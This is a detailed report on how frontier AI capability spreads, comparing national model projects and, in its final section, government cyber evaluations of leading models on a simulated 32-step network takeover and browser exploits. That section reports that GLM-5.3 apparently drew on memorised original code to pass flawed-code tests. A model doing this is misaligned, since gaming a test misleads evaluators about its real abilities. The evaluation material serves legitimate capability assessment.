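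Renting is the largest channel through which Chinese companies get access to chips, because American rules restrict the sale of chips to them but not their use of chips in other countries. Tencent rents from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data. They planned to train their model on about 300 servers they had rented there and fly home with it.

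80,000 Hours reports that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China. Researchers estimate that this should leave Chinese models about 13 months behind, yet across dozens of tests they trail by about six and a half. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has estimated that distillation closes around half of the gap, and considers this equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

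Half of 13 months is six and a half, so distillation would account for the entire difference. That is suspicious because it leaves no role for V3's cheaper training, the methods that Chinese laboratories pass on to each other, or the experience of their staff. Unless the 13-month estimate already allowed for all of those, some of the gain attributed to distillation probably came from skill. The methods behind V3's savings are public, and engineers elsewhere have used many of them.

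Chips and skill also affect each other in practice. DeepSeek developed some of its best methods because its chips had slow connections, and Zhipu adapted GLM-5 to seven makes of Chinese chip, which taught its engineers things that a company with plenty of Nvidia hardware doesn't need to learn. But scarcity also slows learning, because every trial run uses chips that could be training the next model or serving customers. A laboratory with several times the compute can run several times as many trials, so a shortage of chips eventually leads to a shortage of know-how.

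## South Korea's contest to build a model from scratch

The Chinese laboratories had years of practice with large models before they came close to the frontier. In June 2025 South Korea began a contest for companies with much less experience. Its Ministry of Science and ICT wanted a sovereign model, meaning one built and controlled at home with state sponsorship, that would reach about 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best models. The ministry supplied chips and data but did not let contestants start from anyone else's weights. The contest is therefore a good test of whether competent people without frontier experience can train such a model themselves.

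### The rules

In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams from fifteen applicants. The lead organisations were Naver Cloud, part of the company behind South Korea's main search engine; LG AI Research; the mobile operator SK Telecom; NC AI, which belongs to a games company; and Upstage, a start-up. SK Telecom, LG and Naver had all trained language models before ChatGPT appeared. The ministry planned to judge the teams about every six months, drop the weakest each time and have two winners by the end of 2026.

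*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, SemiAnalysis, 2026) puts the total budget at about $350 million. For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver and shared them among the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data for all the teams, mostly Korean books, news and broadcasts. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. That was little compared with what Meta was then reportedly offering researchers with frontier experience.

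Judges awarded up to 40 points for benchmarks (standard tests of a model's abilities), 35 for the opinions of outside experts and 25 for those of people who had tried the models. In the second round, 25 of the benchmark points came from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, which combines difficult tests into one score. The rest came from tests by a South Korean government agency.

### Two disputes over borrowed weights

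According to Kan and colleagues, the ministry made clear which foreign components a team could use only after the teams had submitted their first models. A team could copy a foreign architecture, but it had to initialise and train the weights of every component itself, however minor the component.

In January 2026 this rule eliminated Naver Cloud. Its model handled images and sound through encoders, separate networks that turn a picture or recording into numbers a language model can process. Naver had taken the encoders' weights from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. Naver said it had already developed its own encoders and could swap them in at any time, but the ministry would not reinstate it. NC AI was eliminated in the same round with the lowest score.

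Two weeks earlier, on 1 January, the head of Sionic AI, another South Korean start-up, had accused Upstage of building its model, Solar Open, from the weights of Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. The main evidence was that the two models' normalisation weights had a similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means identical in pattern. These weights are scaling factors that keep the numbers inside a model within a manageable range.

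The measure, cosine similarity, is misleading for these weights because they are mostly positive and close to each other in size. For two unrelated lists with the same average *m* and the same typical spread *s*, the similarity is about *m*² / (*m*² + *s*²). If the average is 1 and the spread is 0.1, that is 1 / 1.01, or 0.99. Two models trained separately could therefore easily have looked like copies.

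Upstage replied by opening its training logs and saved versions of the model at a public session in Seoul, and the accuser apologised. Logs are strong evidence of whether a model was trained from scratch, because training from random weights begins with a much higher error rate than training from a finished model.

Neither dispute shows that a team lacked the skill to train a language model. Naver had saved itself some work on a side component, and Upstage had done what the rules required. The disputes do show that the ministry treated borrowed weights as dependence on a foreign company and borrowed methods as legitimate, although a team that copies a design, training code and data also avoids a great deal of work. The model that did best on benchmarks in the next round relied heavily on a borrowed design, training code and data.

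### Motif's five months

To replace Naver, the ministry held an extra selection and in February 2026 admitted Motif Technologies, a company with fewer than thirty staff and $17 million in funding. Motif had split off a year earlier from Moreh, which makes software for running AI on large numbers of chips, so its staff probably knew more about using many chips together than those at a typical start-up. Motif's first model, released in June 2025, had 2.6 billion weights, its second had 12.7 billion, and Motif 3, released in July 2026, has 314 billion.

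The OhmyNews account of the contest credits Motif with developing its own architecture, tokenizer (which cuts text into the pieces a model reads), optimiser and kernels (the low-level routines that run on the chips). Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) gives a more modest description. The attention mechanism is a new combination, but one half comes from DeepSeek. The optimiser is Muon, which others had published, and Motif added an efficient way to divide its calculations among many chips. Motif trained the tokenizer itself using published code. It wrote several kernels, but for the heaviest calculation it used a DeepSeek library, the fastest of those it compared.

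Most of the data was public too. Motif trained the model on about 12.5 trillion tokens, and roughly 70 per cent came from collections that Nvidia has released for anyone to use. Nvidia used a lot of judgement in selecting and cleaning that text, and Motif got the benefit of it for free.

Motif's own additions still helped, including a tokenizer that treats frequent word sequences, such as "of the", as single tokens. The company estimates that other companies' tokenizers would have split the same text into more than 15 trillion tokens, so Motif had at least a sixth fewer to process.

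Motif also had to repair the published methods. Motif 3, like DeepSeek V3, is a mixture of experts, and it had the same difficulty sharing tokens evenly among them. Experts that get more tokens early in training improve faster, so the router, the part of the model that assigns tokens, may choose them more and more until the others are useless. Motif combined DeepSeek's published remedy with several of its own, but the balance still occasionally collapsed in the first few layers. Each time, the team copied the router from a healthy neighbouring layer into the broken one and continued training. It saw no further collapse after these replacements.

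A technique from Moonshot's Kimi K2 caused a different fault. To calculate how much each earlier word matters, a model multiplies "queries" from the current word by "keys" from earlier ones. If the largest result exceeds a limit, Moonshot's method shrinks the queries and the keys by equal factors. In Motif's design, five sets of queries share each set of keys. In early trials, the shared keys shrank faster than training could restore them and drifted towards zero.

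Motif solved this by shrinking the queries more than the keys. When a result is twice the limit, the equal split multiplies both by 0.71, while Motif's version multiplies the keys by about 0.81 and the queries by about 0.62. Both methods halve the result. A reader of the Kimi K2 paper could not have known that this change would be necessary, because the fault appears only when the method is used with a design like Motif's. Zhipu had similar trouble with the methods it borrowed from DeepSeek.

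Kan and colleagues estimate that all the compute for Motif 3, including experiments, would cost about $15 million at current prices. A rough measure of the computation in a model's main training run is the number of weights it uses per token multiplied by the number of training tokens. By that measure, Motif 3 took about 30 per cent as much computation as DeepSeek V3 and a tenth as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

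Motif is the contest's best evidence that unwritten know-how is a weak barrier to building a good large model. A small team went from a model with 2.6 billion weights to one with 314 billion in thirteen months, mostly by combining published work and fixing what broke. But the team had trained two smaller models first and came from a company that specialised in the necessary software, so a team without that background would probably have needed longer.

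### The August round

On 18 August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif, while LG, SK Telecom and Upstage went through. The ministry at first published only the highest and average scores, but Motif objected, the other teams agreed to disclosure, and on 27 August the ministry released all the scores. The scores in the table come from 최, 안 and 서 (2026), *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, and the index figures come from Lee (2026), *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*.

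| Team and model | Weights | Index score | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 688 billion | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage, Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif, Motif 3 | 314 billion | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

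Motif came first on benchmarks and last with both experts and users. It complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index shrank to only about four points in the contest. The ministry appears to have converted the index score out of 100 into a mark out of 25, which cut every gap to a quarter of its size. No model scored close to 100, and a fairer formula might have given full marks to the best existing model, which scored 63. Under that formula, Motif would have gained on LG but still finished last, about a point behind it.

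The users' scores hurt Motif most. They came from 49 AI professionals and 185 members of the public, and Kan and colleagues report that the participants knew which company had made each model. LG and SK Telecom are household names in South Korea, unlike Motif. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, attributed Motif's lower marks to usability and applicability (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The ministry added that it had agreed the criteria with the teams beforehand.

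Experts also scored criteria such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", on which large companies have an advantage. These scores are reasonable if the aim is a model that Korean firms and offices will adopt, but they are a poor measure of who can train one. The index is more useful for that.

The index tests mainly English, while the contest was meant to produce models for South Korea. In the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Upstage claims that its model roughly equals DeepSeek V4 Pro on a test of Korean office work, but Upstage ran that comparison itself. A developer can also train a model to do well on the kinds of tests an index contains. Kan and colleagues consider this possibility for Motif but do not think it could justify ranking the model last, since a lead of ten points has nearly always reflected a real difference in ability. Motif's poor showing with users is weak evidence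 against their view.

### How many months behind

In January the best South Korean model scored 32 on the index and the world's best, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 51. By August the best South Korean model was Motif 3, with 47, and the world's best was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with 63, according to 이, a reporter for the news agency Newspim. The gap had fallen from 19 points to 16, which the ministry presented as proof that South Korea had become the third AI power after the United States and China.

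GPT-5.2 had already passed 47 by January, so Motif 3 was at least six months behind when it came out in July. The lag can also be estimated from how fast the best score rose, which was 12 points in the seven months between the two comparisons, or about 1.7 points a month. If it had been rising at the same pace before January, a 19-point gap corresponded to about eleven months and a 16-point gap to about nine. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two pairs of scores. Artificial Analysis also changes the tests in its index from time to time, and a change between January and August would make the comparison unreliable.

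80,000 Hours estimates that Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones. Motif's lag is not much longer, considering how much less compute it had.

The ministry's claim of progress depends entirely on Motif, which was not in the contest in January and which the ministry removed in August. The best of the remaining models, Upstage's, scored 37, 26 points below Claude Opus 5. The finalists were therefore further behind the frontier in August than the first-round teams had been in January, by about fifteen months on the same conversion. They were also far below the original target, since 95 per cent of Claude Opus 5's 63 is 60.

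The ministry designed the contest and had an interest in a good result. In August, Ryu said that the gap had narrowed. By October the ministry was seeking money for a larger programme, and Ryu said the gap had widened since Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared in April, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* reported. Both statements may be partly true, because the August comparison measured only models that had index scores. Each time, though, the ministry emphasised the reading that suited its immediate purpose.

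### Skill or chips

The government's chip support rose from about 768 Nvidia B200s in the first half of 2026 to about 1,000 in the second. These figures appear to be per team, since Kan and colleagues report that Motif alone had 768. If so, differences in government support do not explain the teams' 16-point spread on the index. LG and SK Telecom could also add their own hardware, yet the two start-ups outscored them with much smaller models.

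The difference between the teams must therefore come largely from skill, choices or luck. LG took a risk by making the next version of its model more than three times as large as its first-round model, K-EXAONE-236B-A23B, which has 236 billion weights. A new size can bring new faults, which a team has to find while the contest continues. Lim Woo-hyung, who jointly heads LG AI Research, admitted that the improvement might look modest, but called the round a technical test that LG had to go through to reach the frontier. He said the team would use the know-how it had gained to reach its final target (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*).

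LG seems to have quickly acquired some of what it lacked. In November it opened K-EXAONE 2.5, a version of 2.0 with further training. LG said the model's overall performance on 24 benchmarks had improved by more than 70 per cent in eight weeks, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026). Its score on a test of automating office tasks rose from 16.9 to 74.6, close to the 74.9 of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

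Such a leap suggests that the underlying model was sound in August and that its post-training was incomplete. But LG ran the tests itself, and it had reason to focus on the benchmarks that had hurt it in the second round. Another Newspim reporter, 이, notes in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* that V4.1 Flash is one of DeepSeek's lightweight models and LG had cut the new version from ten languages to two.

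Compute better explains the gap between these teams and the frontier. Motif's own comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro fits this. Motif 3 scored higher on command-line tasks (74.9 against 64.0) but lower on scientific programming (40.6 against 50.0) and factual recall (30.1 against 42.9). Carefully chosen practice tasks can make a model good at using a computer, whereas factual recall depends more on many weights and a lot of training text, both of which require compute. Motif took its competitors' scores from public leaderboards, so the test conditions may have differed slightly.

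The contestants told the ministry that competing at the frontier would mean pooling resources. The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026) describes the government's response, a separate programme worth 4.7 trillion won, about ten times the contest's estimated budget. The programme allots 3.9 trillion won to 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and 0.8 trillion to training data. That leaves nothing for recruiting researchers, although the participating companies must match the money and may spend some of theirs on staff. The companies had an interest in the advice they gave, since they stood to benefit from the new programme, but the government has evidently concluded that it is mainly short of chips.

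A shortage of chips had probably limited the South Korean teams' practice, as it does in China. Ryu said in October that a year earlier South Korea had been severely short of chips and few companies were trying to build their own models. The contest gave several teams their first chance to train at this scale. According to Kan and colleagues, Motif got the highest index score with fewer than thirty people, so a large staff was apparently not essential.

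The final round has been delayed. The ministry now expects to choose two of the three remaining teams in February 2027, and the frontier programme is due to begin in March, according to The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*. LG aims to finish its third-round model by January. The finalists will be offered places in the larger programme first, but it will also be open to others.

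Kan and colleagues think Motif may have to move abroad to find money and chips without further support from the contest. They had also heard that some expert judges marked Motif down because they feared foreign investors would take its technology out of the country. The contest required teams to publish their technical components, and Motif has released its weights, a detailed report and example training code. If the company leaves, South Korean competitors will still have those files, but not the people who noticed the keys shrinking and worked out why.

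## Three other national model projects: the United Arab Emirates, Switzerland and India

South Korea gave chips to companies that already had engineers. The United Arab Emirates could pay for compute but had few experienced researchers of its own. Switzerland had a new public supercomputer and academics who had never used it to train a large model. India had plenty of engineers, but its companies had little compute. Institutions in the last three countries have trained models from scratch, and the Emirati and Swiss teams have published detailed accounts of what went wrong.

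### Falcon: experience from abroad

The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, began writing the software to train its Falcon models in August 2022 and started training in December. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes three models, the largest with 180 billion weights. The institute trained the largest model on 3.5 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, using up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips rented from Amazon.

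The paper has only 14 authors, and some of their experience came from France. Julien Launay and Daniel Hesslow, for example, worked for LightOn, a Paris company, and had co-written a study that informed the design of BLOOM. The team tested many published recommendations itself, using models with 1 to 3 billion weights that it could train overnight or in a few days.

Hardware caused much of the trouble. With 4,096 chips, one day of training adds up to more than 11 years of chip use, so some chips were bound to fail. The usual cause was damaged memory, which did not always trigger an error message and typically made calculations return invalid numbers. The team could not keep a list of bad machines, because Amazon assigned it a new, anonymous set after every restart. The team learned to run large test calculations before each start and to watch for invalid numbers as the chips exchanged data.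 Amazon also did not disclose how its machines were connected, so the team measured the speed of the links and placed the parts of the model accordingly.

The error rate jumped on nine occasions while the team was training its two larger models. Each time, the team returned to a saved version and skipped the next billion tokens, a remedy similar to one Google had published for its PaLM model.

The institute released its largest Falcon model in September 2023. On four tests of knowledge and common sense, it scored above GPT-3.5, which was ten months old, and below GPT-4, which was six months old, so it lagged by six to ten months. The team thought compute probably explained most of the gap, since GPT-4 had allegedly used four to five times as much. But the paper covers only pretraining, so it does not show how good the team was at post-training. The institute's later Falcon models have been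 much smaller.

### K2: a misleading trial

Abu Dhabi's AI university, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), has since trained larger models than the institute's recent ones. It also recruited abroad. Its president, Eric Xing, came from Carnegie Mellon University in the US, and its model-building institute has a laboratory in Silicon Valley. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes the university's first K2 model, which has 65 billion weights and is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. *K2-V2* (2025) describes the second, a model with 70 billion weights that the team trained from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens.

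The clearest fault the K2-V2 team reports concerned the learning rate, which sets how far each error moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. The team had tested several ways of doing this on a trial model with 257 million weights, and lowering the rate to zero worked slightly better than stopping at a tenth of the peak. But in the main run, the model stopped improving once the rate fell below 1 per cent of its peak. The team held the rate at 1 per cent for the rest of pretraining, and the model began learning again. The problem had not appeared in the trial model, which was about 270 times smaller. A team that did not know how a healthy run should look at that stage might have mistaken the stall for the normal end of training.

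MBZUAI built K2 Think, a reasoning model released in September 2025, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B instead of its own weights. The K2-V2 team argues that researchers learn little from training a weak base model to reason, which probably explains the choice. The team designed K2-V2 to be a better base for reasoning training. It still relied on a small model from the French company Mistral to write about 950 billion words of questions and answers for K2-V2's data.

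The team claims that K2-V2 beats Qwen2.5-72B and comes close to Qwen3-235B. When K2-V2 appeared in December 2025, those open-weight models were 15 and 8 months old, and their developer, Alibaba, was itself behind the American laboratories.

### Apertus: training on a shared supercomputer

According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), Switzerland decided to build a model after the launch of Alps, a public supercomputer with about 11,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, prompted the idea. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists a core team of 17 and about 70 other contributors, most of them from the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL or the national supercomputing centre. They trained two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40 per cent of the text was not in English.

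The Swiss team trained from scratch partly to respect the wishes of people who had opted out of AI training. It applied their choices of January 2025 to older copies of their websites as well. Building on Llama or Qwen would have meant accepting whatever text the developer had used. The team did use foreign models in post-training, however. It used a version of Llama to score answers on ordinary subjects, and Qwen to check whether answers on controversial ones followed a charter of Swiss values.

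The main work took about eight months, with pretraining from March to early August 2025. The larger model alone used more than 6 million chip hours. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes what the supercomputing centre had to learn. Its engineers knew how to run scientific simulations, which are usually shorter than training runs and place different demands on the machine.

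At first, training speed varied widely between runs with identical settings. One cause was other scientists' jobs competing for the same disks, so the engineers moved the training data to faster storage. Another was small control messages getting stuck in network traffic, which the engineers traced with help from the manufacturers.

A bug in Linux also kept crashing machines during long runs. Linux developers had published a fix in 2022, but the newest version that the centre had approved for Alps did not include it, so the engineers added it to Nvidia's driver. The hard part was finding the cause, since the fix was already available to download.

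Some faults rarely showed up in small tests. During reinforcement learning, each machine ran several copies of the model, and each copy chose a random port, a numbered channel for network traffic. The chance that two copies on the same machine would choose the same port was about 0.6 per cent. With 256 machines, the chance of at least one clash was 1 − 0.994²⁵⁶, or nearly 80 per cent, which made long jobs impractical until the engineers corrected the software.

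The researchers had less trouble with the model itself. The error rate never jumped seriously during normal pretraining. When they switched to one-byte numbers late in the run, training became 26 per cent faster, but the error rate rose sharply after about 300 billion tokens. They went back to a saved version and to two-byte numbers. DeepSeek had made one-byte training work for V3 and published its method months earlier. The Swiss team had also considered a mixture of experts, V3's other large source of savings in computation, but had not tested the design enough to risk using it. A team may therefore be unable to use a published method if it lacks the time or experience to adapt it.

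The researchers also suspect that they set the 70-billion model's learning rate too low, because it improved less than they expected in the last stage of training. Its peak rate was a fifteenth of K2-V2's, although the two teams used different optimizers, so the rates are not strictly comparable. The Swiss team did not have time to test other values on large models.

The larger Apertus model averaged 67.5 per cent on general language tests, compared with 67.3 for Llama 3.1 70B and 69.8 for Qwen2.5-72B. Those models were 14 and 12 months old when Apertus came out in September 2025. Apertus scored 58.9 on knowledge tests, below the 62.0 of OLMo 2, a fully open American model with less than half as many weights.

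A year later Apertus had passed four million downloads but was still weak at some important tasks, according to *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). Version 1.5, released in July 2026, reasons better and can also process images and sound. The developers had lacked conversations with ordinary users, but Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that since September customers of the Swiss company Proton have been able to share their chats with the researchers.

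### Sarvam: borrowed weights, then its own

The Bangalore start-up Sarvam AI has alternated between training its own models and adapting other people's. Its early model OpenHathi, with 7 billion weights, was adapted from Meta's Llama 2. In August 2024 it published a model of its own with only 2 billion weights, trained on 4 trillion tokens, half of them in Indian languages, according to *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (2025). For Sarvam M, with 23.6 billion weights, it adapted a model from Mistral, presumably because it could not yet afford to pretrain one of that size.

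Government compute changed that. The IndiaAI Mission, a national programme with a budget of 103.72 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion), selected Sarvam as one of 12 organisations to build Indian models. India's Press Information Bureau values the support for Sarvam at 2.47 billion rupees in money and compute, a little under $30 million. Sarvam then trained two mixture-of-experts models from scratch, one with 30 billion weights on 16 trillion tokens and the other with 105 billion weights on 12 trillion tokens. Open Source For You (2026) reports that the data-centre company Yotta supplied the infrastructure and Nvidia gave technical help.

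Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes precautions more than failures. The company balanced the load among the models' experts much as DeepSeek did for V3, and the larger model's attention method also comes from DeepSeek. Sarvam found that most public practice problems were too easy and too similar, so it wrote many of its own. These choices are sensible, but they are weak evidence of which skills the team lacked.

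Sarvam claims that its 105-billion-parameter model equals or beats most models of its class, and the company's table shows it ahead of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on some tests and behind on others. The announcement's text credits the smaller model with 88.3 on a mathematics competition, but the table gives 80.0. Independent results are much less favorable. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gives the two models 18 and 12 on its Intelligence Index, up from 8 for Sarvam M. The larger model was 33 points behind GPT-5.2's January score, or about 19 months on the conversion used for the South Korean models, though this extrapolates far beyond the seven months over which that rate was measured.

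However, Sarvam aimed to serve speakers of Indian languages, and the mainly English index hardly measures performance in those languages. The company translated 110 questions into 22 languages and had Google's Gemini 3 compare the answers. Sarvam's larger model won about 90 per cent of the comparisons. Sarvam designed this test too, but a lead that large is unlikely to come from the design alone.

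Most Indian projects are much smaller. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) notes that most open Tamil models adapt an existing one. The paper presents a new Tamil model trained from scratch, but with only 2.5 billion weights.

### Compute against experience

The computation column below uses the same rough measure as for Motif 3, which excludes trial runs and post-training.

| Project and model | Scarce input | Computation (DeepSeek V3 = 1) | Lag | What the team learned between its first and latest model |
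|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, Falcon-180B | Local experience | 1.2 | 6 to 10 months behind OpenAI | To keep 4,096 chips working, up from 384 |
| UAE, K2-V2 | Local experience | 1.6 | 8 to 15 months behind Alibaba's open models | To build a base model it could use in place of Qwen |
| Switzerland, Apertus 70B | Experience of large runs | 1.9 | About 14 months behind Meta's open model, more on knowledge | To add images, sound and better reasoning |
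| India, Sarvam 105B | Chips | 0.2 | About 19 months behind OpenAI | To train from scratch a model 50 times larger |

The lags are measured against different competitors, so they cannot be ranked directly. K2-V2 and Apertus are still useful to compare because both have 70 billion weights and nearly the same basic design, both teams published their data and methods, and the models came out three months apart. The K2 team had already trained a model of about that size, while Apertus was the first complete project on this scale at Alps. Apertus used more computation but scored below Qwen2.5-72B, which the K2 team says K2-V2 outperforms.

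This suggests that experience mattered, but language coverage is an obvious alternative explanation. Apertus was trained on about 9 trillion tokens of English and code, fewer than K2-V2, because its developers wanted it to work in many languages. It scored highest of the models they compared on one multilingual reasoning test. The opt-out rule also removed text that other developers could use. Each team ran its own tests, and Almazrouei and colleagues found that changing the wording of a prompt can move some scores by 10 to 20 points.

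Sarvam's largest model used about a ninth of Apertus's computation, but it is weak evidence that experience cannot make up for a lack of chips. Motif got 47 on the index four months later with only slightly more computation than Sarvam. Sarvam also lacked the relevant experience, because the largest model it had previously pretrained had 2 billion weights. Chips may also have been less scarce than its training run suggests. At $2.05 an hour, its government support would pay for about 13 million chip hours, more than twice what Apertus 70B used. But that support also covers speech models, and much of it may have arrived too late for these runs.

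Teams with ample compute and little experience probably lagged further behind the frontier than experienced teams with little compute. The main evidence is that DeepSeek's V3 used about half as much computation as Apertus and was much closer to the frontier. Falcon is consistent with this, because the Emirati institute brought in people who already had experience.

Three projects with such different purposes and dates cannot settle whether unwritten know-how slows the spread of frontier AI. The Falcon team wanted to match the best models, the Swiss team wanted a public model trained on lawful data, and Sarvam wanted a model that Indians could use in their own languages. In 2023 Falcon had to catch up with models that were mostly products of pretraining, whereas the later projects also had to learn how to train a model to reason.

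Switzerland may soon provide a cleaner comparison. Its researchers are training Apertus 2.0, the largest model they can train on their own machines, on the Alps supercomputer and plan to release it in early 2027. If they keep the same rules on data and languages and come closer to the frontier, more chips will not explain the gain. Experience will not explain all of it either, because they will also have had another year to read other people's published methods.

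## Claude Mythos and the argument that capability spreads regardless

The national projects measured themselves against different rivals on different tests, which makes their lags hard to compare. Comparison is easier in computer security, because one government body has tested many of the leading models on the same simulated attack. It is also a field where people often argue that nobody can contain frontier AI. They say that other companies, states and criminals will soon have the capabilities a leading laboratory has now, and that missing know-how will hardly slow them.

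### The 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, built an exercise called The Last Ones on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take control of all of it. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish the multi-step cyber test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on separate expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

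The simulated network was an easier target than most real ones because it had no defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems when given access and told to, but AISI could not say how it would do against well-defended ones.

### Who matched it, and when

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. It finished the simulation in two of ten attempts in AISI's first test, Digital Today reported, and by May AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the figure at three in ten. Anthropic had meanwhile given AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 came out too soon after Mythos Preview for OpenAI to have trained it in response, so the two laboratories probably developed this ability separately.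 AISI took the result as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

The Chinese open-weight models took longer. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in June, got to step 11 on average. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July, a hundred days after Anthropic's announcement, and finished once in ten attempts. By then four closed models had finished, the best of them seven times in ten. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, while K3 averaged 17. These figures come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser.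 The leading models achieved the most serious kind of exploit on an average of 20 flaws, and K3 on none.

Z.ai came closer in August with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai thought the model's security scores high enough to hold back the weights for two weeks of further testing. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own figures for finding flaws, which are 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 83.8 for Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model that came under a US licence order in June. However, on a benchmark of turning flaws into exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.

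Anthropic rated GLM-5.3, a Chinese competitor's model, more highly. In Anthropic's tests, it developed working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos (The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, said that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous, but not in overstating the quality of a competitor's product.

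The security company Irregular found a larger gap. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. Irregular also gave GLM-5.3 open-source code with flaws deliberately added. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, as Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports. Some scores may therefore overstate the model's ability, because remembering the original code is easier than understanding the flawed version. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so this need not favour GLM-5.3 in comparisons.

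### How many months behind

In July AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI matched each open model with a closed model that scored about the same and counted the months between their releases. It used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and the longer simulated attacks.

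Others have made similar estimates. The Decoder reported in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, put open models 5.7 months behind. Barry reported in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Lag on security tests |
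|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 5 months on short tasks, more than 7 on the 32-step attack |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 months on short tasks, just under 7 on the 32-step attack |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 6 to 7 months |

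V4 Pro's result on the 32-step attack falls outside AISI's headline range. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the strongest models for security even when new. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few of them and cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks security skill or has lost track of a long plan.

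CAISI and Epoch AI differ by two or three months on how far GLM-5.3 trails the top closed models. They used different tests, and they may also have counted from different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that the best open model scored about the same as the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". If they were counting back from October, GLM-5.3 was about level with the top closed models of March or April, four to five months before its release.

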